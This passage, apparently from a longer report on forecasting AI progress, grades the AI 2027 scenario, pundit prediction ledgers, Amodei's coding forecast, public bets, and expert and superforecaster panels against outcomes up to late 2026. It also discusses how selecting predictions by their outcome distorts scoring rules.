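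The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged only 53%, since the overall mean was 75%. The authors preferred the lower figure because they were mainly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI, and the seven predictions barely test that. Their reasoning is sound, and it is hard to call it self-serving because it gave them a worse grade.

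The choice changes the dates a lot. In the scenario, AI research starts to accelerate sharply at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing those 21 months by the pace, then counting from publication, gives a new date.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February 2026 | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February 2026 | December 2027 |
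| 75% | Mean of individual predictions, February 2026 | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 |

This simple stretching assumes a constant pace. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, so they moved the date from late 2027 to mid-2028.

The lowest grade was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers and programmers. Progress on this measure was about 17% as fast as the scenario predicted. This looks damaging because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the low grade mainly to a change in their estimate of the starting level of uplift.

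For example, using invented numbers, suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI made programmers 10% faster, and predicted 30% by December. Later evidence suggests that the April figure was 2% and the December figure was 14%. Uplift has then risen by 4 of the predicted 20 points from the original 10% baseline, a pace of 20%, but by 12 points from the corrected 2% baseline, a pace of 60%. If uplift is one of five equally weighted categories, the correction raises the overall average by eight points.

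The lower figure is the right one for judging the forecast, because the authors were wrong about the starting conditions. The higher figure is better for estimating how fast uplift is now growing.

A mistake in a graph raises the same issue. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. It calls this length the AI's "time horizon". Progress on this measure was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model. But the graph they originally published mistakenly showed a faster curve, and progress was 66% of that pace. Readers in 2025 saw the faster curve, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

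By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. The project had also dropped from its grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. The team also wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, its biggest error. There are reasonable arguments for each change, but changing the list after seeing the results can move the average in either direction.

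The August update also recorded a clear miss. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects and make acquiring computing power a high priority. The authors thought they would probably have heard if that had happened.

### The reversal in November 2026

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research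 right now*, 2026).

AI's effect on AI research had been the scenario's weakest point in February, but now the actual effect was ahead of the scenario's prediction. The evidence is a single estimate by METR for one company, Anthropic, and at the low end of METR's range the effect would probably not be ahead. The estimate still deserves some weight because METR is independent of the scenario's authors and had unusually deep access to Anthropic.

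It also exposed a failure in the forecasters' more formal predictions. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their statistical model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. People noticed this forecast because it failed, so it is weak evidence of the model's average accuracy. Still, the 2025 story was more accurate than the August 2026 probabilities.

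The authors then moved their forecasts much earlier, and now thought it likely that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. His forecasts for a different milestone, fully automated coding, had also changed. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

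A good forecaster should update on new evidence, but this leaves a later grader with several forecasts to choose from, and a sympathetic grader could pick whichever turned out best. Metaculus avoids this by averaging a person's score over the whole life of a question, and a grader could score Kokotajlo's published medians the same way.

Outside reactions differed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecast had moved in the right direction but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that many people were only now making updates they should have made months earlier.

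*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) was much more critical. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work to estimate the length of real research tasks that their AI systems could complete 80% of the time. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 114 times as long as the estimate for Google.

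These ratios suggest that METR's benchmark is a poor guide to messier work inside a company. This is a serious problem for the scenario, because its authors used time horizons to predict when AI would automate such work. The ratios don't show that the authors badly misjudged progress on the benchmark itself, which had been at 66% to 104% of the predicted pace. Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible, since an AI that fails at long tasks may still speed up researchers by doing many short ones.

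### A forecaster chosen for a past success

*Introducing AI 2027* begins with the 2021 essay and says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. Few readers had followed him since 2021. Most heard of the essay because its predictions had done well, much as the public hears about the winner of a large forecasting contest.

How much this matters depends on how many people wrote something similar. Suppose a typical well-informed writer had a 2% chance of doing as well by luck. The chance that at least one would do so would be 87% if a hundred people had written such essays, but about 10% if only five had.

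Few people seem to have written scenarios this specific in 2021, so it is hard to dismiss Kokotajlo's essay as one lucky guess among many. He wrote it for an event called the Vignettes Workshop, which probably produced other scenarios, and grading all of them would be a good test. He challenged critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Two other scenarios link to his, but they date from December 2022 and May 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

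A better reason for caution is that specialists may already have believed much of the scenario. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right. He told Collier that he had extended trends from Cotra's work and asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. A reference forecast based on a 2021 poll of those specialists might have scored almost as well as his.

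But agreeing with a finished scenario is easier than writing one. Kokotajlo thinks good predictions usually come from basic extrapolation about something most people are ignoring, which explains the success of his 2021 scenario well. It also means his advantage may have shrunk, because far more people now follow AI progress.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test of his judgment, because by the time it appeared readers already knew whose forecasts they wanted to check. Five people wrote it, so they share the credit and blame. So far, most of its measurable predictions have come true more slowly than forecast. Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Epoch AI's *How well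 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more mixed results from a survey in which forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and far too low on revenue.

Most of these grades cover the first year and a half of *AI 2027*, when AI improves along fairly familiar lines. The scenario's most disputed claim is that AI will then automate its own development and go from replacing programmers to superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* extends fewer years ahead than his first essay but requires getting more technological changes right. Even if reality had matched the scenario exactly so far, that would be only indirect evidence about what happens after those changes begin.

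## Ledgers and bets on AI company leaders and sceptics

Kokotajlo's scenarios are long texts that graders can check from start to finish. Most public forecasts about AI are remarks in interviews or posts, and someone else later decides which ones to check. Several outsiders now keep lists of these predictions, mostly ones made by heads of AI companies and well-known researchers. The lists are useful for finding who predicted what, but they are much weaker as track records because whether a prediction is listed often depends on how it turned out.

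### How a prediction gets onto a list

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what its editors call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had eleven entries, five of them with a final verdict. One had correctly predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The four misses were a 2016 claim about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and claims by the company leaders Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

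For each entry, the editors write a rule for what counts as success, link to dated evidence and have two AI models check the verdict. Most pundits' predictions get less care, but the rule can change the prediction. Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger's rule is that AI must have displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its evidence is that their number in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that Hinton gave bad advice, but not whether software could read scans better than people in 2021, which is what he predicted.

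Patrick Grady's collection, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), covers predictions dating back to 1958. Its *Methodology & scope* requires that the predictor had a recognisable role in AI, that the prediction names a year or a short window, and that the quotation has a good source. The prediction must also either have proved wrong by its date or still be open and prominent. Grady describes the purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", in a passage that The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* reproduces, but the collection cannot vindicate anyone, because its only statuses are "Closed (falsified)" and "Open" and it has no category for predictions that come true.

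Some of the Archive's entries are statements of probability. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the Archive marks this as falsified. But that phrase could mean as little as 51%, and a person who says 51% expects to be wrong 49% of the time, so one outcome can't refute them.

A scorecard from June 2026 covers only *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published two years earlier. Its maker rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, including enormous growth in AI investment, and one as wrong, that freely downloadable models would fade. Two are open, including AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and two are too early to grade. The maker graded the essay as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024,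 and wrote down what evidence would change each verdict. For example, the prediction about downloadable models would return from "wrong" to "open" if those models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

The maker still chose the eight predictions, and admitted that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so the selection can leave out strategic claims that matter more. One ungraded claim was about AI revenue, which in June seemed well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July. Whether this fulfils the prediction depends on how many companies Aschenbrenner meant to count, but the claim would have been harder to grade a month later.

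The annual State of AI Report follows a simpler rule and grades every forecast it makes. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%. The report chooses its own questions and grades its own answers, so the 48% has the usual problems of a self-made record, but it doesn't drop any forecasts after seeing the results. The Archive's rule would have kept only the 23 misses.

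### What selection by outcome does

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, and those odds are correct. About 20 of the events happen, and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, the best anyone could expect without further information. A list of only the failures would show 80 misses. It would show the same 80 misses for someone who gave every event a 95% chance, although their Brier score would be 0.72.

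Selecting the occasions when something dramatic happened has the opposite effect. After a storm or a financial crash, people ask who saw it coming, and anyone who always predicts disaster qualifies. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch and colleagues, 2015), which named the problem after a weather example that Jeff Baars had presented at the University of Washington, shows that the usual scoring methods fail when graders pick cases by their outcomes. If graders score only the occasions when an event happened, even a proper scoring rule gives its best score to people who always call the event certain.

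Public attention is rarely that one-sided, but a milder version distorts forecasts too. Suppose graders are *w* times as likely to record a prediction if the event happens as if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* then has an expected Brier penalty proportional to

*wp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

If *w* is 1, the forecaster scores best by answering honestly. If *w* is 10 and the forecaster believes 10%, the best answer is 53%. As *w* grows, the best answer approaches 100%. A list that leaves out everything that came true has a *w* of 0, so a forecaster scored on it does best to answer 0% whatever they believe.

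The remedy is to choose cases by something known before the outcome. A meteorologist can score every day with a storm warning, and a grader of AI leaders could log every dated prediction they make in a given month. The Ledger's "loudest" rule could work this way, since a claim can be loud before anyone knows the result. But the entry for Hinton's claim dates from June 2026, almost five years after the deadline, when the claim was famous largely because it had failed.

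### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute. According to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in a year "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The "may" makes the twelve-month forecast almost impossible to grade. The 90% forecast had a deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Three days after the talk, Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", which is how most listeners would have understood it.

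AI's share was much lower at the time. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors put on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the software company JetBrains asked over 15,000 professional developers in mid-2026 about their work in the previous month. They reported that, on average, AI agents had fully written about 47% of their code and that they had written about 27% with no AI help. The industry had therefore not reached 90%, even if every AI-assisted line counts as AI's.

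The forecast looks better inside Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that in autumn 2025 AI was writing about half the code that Anthropic's staff merged (added to a shared codebase), and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code was counted, including scripts that someone runs once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put AI's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, and explained that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their estimates of 90% or more.

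| Meaning of "the code" | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All professional developers' code | 47% in mid-2026 | Wrong, and still wrong |
| New code at Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | Wrong |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in autumn 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Wrong, but close later |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in autumn 2025 | Possibly right |
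| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in autumn 2025 | Probably right |
| Every line that anyone or any AI produces | No measurement | Unknown |

The Google figures come from its chief executive, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The last row gives the interpretation in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). The technology blogger who wrote it had marked the anniversary of Amodei's forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. When the day came, he thought AI probably was producing at least 90% of new lines, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. That may be true, but it changes the question, because a person could type as much code as before while AI's share rose to 99%.

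Amodei, whose company sells coding tools, has graded himself leniently. Seven months after his March 2025 forecast, he told the head of Salesforce that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that it had happened "at least at some places", a qualification the forecast did not include. He also called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". His stronger criteria included AI doing 90% of software engineers' whole tasks, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He was right that people had misread the forecast as predicting mass layoffs.

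The Ledger's verdict of "missed" is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how large the miss was. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, and counting only merged code at Anthropic, Amodei's Brier score is 0.42. Redwood Research expected the actual time to be nine to fifteen months, two to three times Amodei's median. The 80% that Anthropic reported came in month 14. That figure was cautious, since some of the code it didn't credit to AI was also generated automatically.

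In the same talk, Amodei made a larger forecast that is easier to score. He gave "maybe 70 or 80 percent" to AI matching Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and doing any job that people can do remotely, within two to four years. This is nearly a complete probabilistic forecast, but the Ledger's eleven entries don't include it. Anthropic's official expectation is more exact about the date. As Redwood Research points out, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might handle most or all software engineering within six to twelve months, a window that closes in January 2027.

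### Late or wrong

The Ledger's hit rate of one in five makes prominent forecasters look very unreliable. Todd compared many groups' forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that AI company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little". His rule of thumb is that developments they expect in six months take six to 18 months.

These verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger counts predictions that come true late as misses. If leaders predict that five things will happen within six months and all five take nine, they score zero out of five on the Ledger but do well by Todd's rule. Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule if it was about Anthropic, where AI's share of merged code rose from low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% fifteen months later, but not if it was about the whole industry.

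Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that they didn't, and describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a menu on a property website. But he makes an exception for programming, where Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were successful. The Ledger is right to score Altman's prediction as a miss if joining the workforce means doing many kinds of office work, though he could argue it was a hit if programming agents count.

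Musk's claim shows the limits of allowing for delay. In April 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any single human would exist "probably around the end of next year", about 20 months later. Todd's rule stretches six months to as many as 18. Tripling Musk's 20 months in the same way gives a deadline of April 2029, and with that much allowance almost no recent forecast could be marked wrong yet. Graders could avoid this problem by fixing the allowance beforehand, for instance by giving half credit if the predicted event happens late but within one and a half times the stated period.

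Todd's finding also covers an unusual period, in which AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. This makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more accurate than they otherwise would. The company leaders may have known something that others didn't, since they could see their own unreleased models, but we can't tell from 18 months of acceleration whether their forecasts reflected that knowledge or habitual optimism.

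### Marcus on his own record

Gary Marcus publishes predictions each year and grades them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he reviewed seven predictions he had made for 2024 and judged all of them "pretty much right on the money". A critic he had invited to review them asked whether each prediction or its opposite looked truer in hindsight, and scored them 3.25 out of seven. Marcus called the review uncharitable.

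Marcus and the critic disagreed most about his prediction of "no massive advance", to which he had added in brackets that there would be no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Marcus counted a hit because OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024. The critic counted a miss because OpenAI had introduced its o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer. The wording allows either grade, but the release of GPT-5 was at least a definite test. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of a release that year at about 76%. If Marcus thought the chance was 10%, his Brier score on that question was 0.01 and the market's was 0.58. Pundits' predictions can seldom be compared with a forecast from the same time, and this comparison clearly favours Marcus.

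His predictions for 2025 were safer. In nine of the seventeen in his high-confidence group, he predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation. The status quo usually holds, as it did on most of the Good Judgment Project questions that Bo and colleagues studied. Outside that group, he made a riskier prediction, that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose by two thirds between April and October.

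For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree, although Anthropic had already disagreed in writing. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no share price in 2026 could have proved him wrong. To his credit, he expected his new predictions to do worse than the previous year's.

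One of Marcus's worst calls is missing from these lists. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would soon succeed in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1% chance, Marcus's call gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6.

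A reader who knows only Marcus's annual reviews will think he is nearly always right, and one who knows only the Schmidt episode will think he is nearly always wrong. Marcus chose which old statements to review, and Todd picked this quotation after it had failed, so both samples depend on outcomes. Todd was also far off. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.7. Marcus did only a little worse than Todd, a well-informed optimist, on the Brier score, but much worse on the log score.

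### Bets

A bet stops one person from controlling the wording, because an opponent won't accept terms that let the other side win by reinterpretation. It also sets a deadline, and the odds indicate the minimum confidence of each side. Someone who risks $*a* to win $*b* can expect to profit only if they think their chance of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With equal stakes, that minimum is 50%, so a bettor who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure could accept the same terms.

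At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. Three others are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

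The bet is still open. Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and later counted the prediction as correct. Even if AI does all seven of the more ordinary tasks, Brundage needs one of the other three, so the result may depend on someone's opinion of what deserves a prize. Judges could already disagree about whether solving a Millennium Prize problem is a Nobel-calibre discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

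Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, made a bet with a much clearer test. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when an AI system from Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

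This is the one hit on the AI Forecast Ledger, which credits Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold. But if his probability was close to 16%, he thought an AI was about five times as likely not to win it. He won the bet because he thought gold was about twice as likely as Christiano did. His Brier score was about 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If no AI had won gold, his 16% would have scored 0.03, but the Ledger's method would presumably have counted it as a miss.

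People can therefore win a bet on something they think unlikely. At odds corresponding to a 12% chance, Yudkowsky would have risked $12 to win $88. Yudkowsky and Christiano would each have gained $4 on average by their own estimates, so both would have been sensible to accept. A count of bets won would not show how close their views were.

Betting records also depend heavily on which bets people make. A bet needs two people who disagree and can find each other, so a mistake that almost everyone makes, such as underestimating AI in mathematics, produces few bets. People can decline any offer that looks unfavourable, and nobody records the offers they decline. Caplan's perfect betting record, for example, came mostly from taking the safe side.

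The choice of question can also decide who wins. Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of the same Olympiads. In 2025 DeepMind's system solved all but the last and hardest of the six problems. If that forecast had become the famous one, people would remember it as a success for Christiano. Opponents could limit this effect by each writing ten questions and both giving probabilities for all twenty, including those they agree on.

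## Expert panels that ask everyone the same AI questions

A forecasting panel puts the same list of questions to hundreds of people, so nobody can choose only the subjects that suit them, and anyone can compare their answers without the adjustments that ForecastBench needs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has organised two such panels, and most participants in both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

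### The tournament of 2022

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to argue persuasively as well as to forecast accurately.

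Most of the 172 questions concern later dates, but 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the chance each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
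|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row, but still did poorly. If each row had been a yes/no question, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. All four results depended on rapid improvement in AI models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

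Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

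In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. These results could mean that the AI experts understood something the superforecasters missed, or only that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

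But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A commentator who is as accurate as an expert may therefore still be less accurate than a simple trend extrapolation, at least on questions like these.

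### Near-term accuracy and long-term fears

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. If they did, readers could use short-term results to decide whose warnings about 2100 to believe. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the institute concluded that near-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term views are most credible.

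The two could still be related. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a weak link. The accuracy scores also covered several subjects, and someone's forecast of the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of how well they understand AI. A score based only on AI questions would have depended on a handful of related outcomes.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge guarantees a clear answer, but strictly speaking the question is then about Bostrom's opinion.

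### A panel that answers every month

The tournament recorded what people thought in 2022. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people about once a month to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

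Each survey has five or six questions with written resolution criteria. Experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, and the institute adds accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

When a question is about a quantity, panellists usually give three numbers: a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below; a low figure, which they give a 25% chance of being too high; and a high figure, which they give a 25% chance of being too low. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to show that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A group's median therefore does not show the wide range of opinion within the group.

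The table compares some of the forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026. FrontierMath consists of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
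| Length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and later checked his own and other people's forecasts. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, which was close to the level AI reached. Only 23% of the experts gave a median of 90% or more for that year. But he predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, and the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025.

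The task lengths in the third row are METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly what the median expert expected for December. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

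The programming result comes from a short test, so it is less dramatic than it looks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already matched the 33% that the median expert expected for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each additional problem solved raises a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

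Todd blames his own low forecasts partly on how he read the graphs. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in points instead of ratios. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% eighteen months later, while continued doubling gives 32%.

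### Forecasts that held up, and errors that can't show yet

Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd reports that it hasn't. They deserve some credit, because many people were predicting sudden mass unemployment. But forecasting little change over a year or two is usually safe, and the panellists also greatly underestimated how capable AI would become. Someone who had known this might well have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong, so the panellists may have been right partly because two mistakes cancelled out.

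A forecast about AI at work shows how organisers can cause an error. Most people expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown panellists a starting figure of 2% of work hours, from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. People who saw 2% and answered 4% were predicting that use would double. If 4.1% and 5.7% measure the same thing, use grew by only about 40%, so these people overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

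Underestimates are also easier to find than overestimates in an early check, for the same reason that some questions can resolve early only as yes. AI has already passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but that question is still open.

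This bias can't explain all of the panel's error. The 2022 tournament's benchmark results were also far above expectations, and by December 2025 FrontierMath scores had already passed the figure that Todd, who was more bullish than most panellists, had forecast for a year later. The panel did underestimate AI, though the error may look smaller in the full set of answers than in the early ones.

### A prize problem solved decades early

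The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

A median date doesn't give a probability for 2026, so calculating a Brier score requires a further assumption. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, for a Brier score of 0.92. A researcher who expected progress to start slowly would have given a lower chance.

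The same series of surveys had produced a slightly earlier date the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the researchers' answer for such a problem as 27 years, or about 2050. The later date may only mean that different researchers replied, since the two surveys did not follow a fixed group of people and it would be odd if researchers had become less impressed by AI during 2024.

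The institute's panel, LEAP, asked experts for probabilities on a similar question between August and September 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

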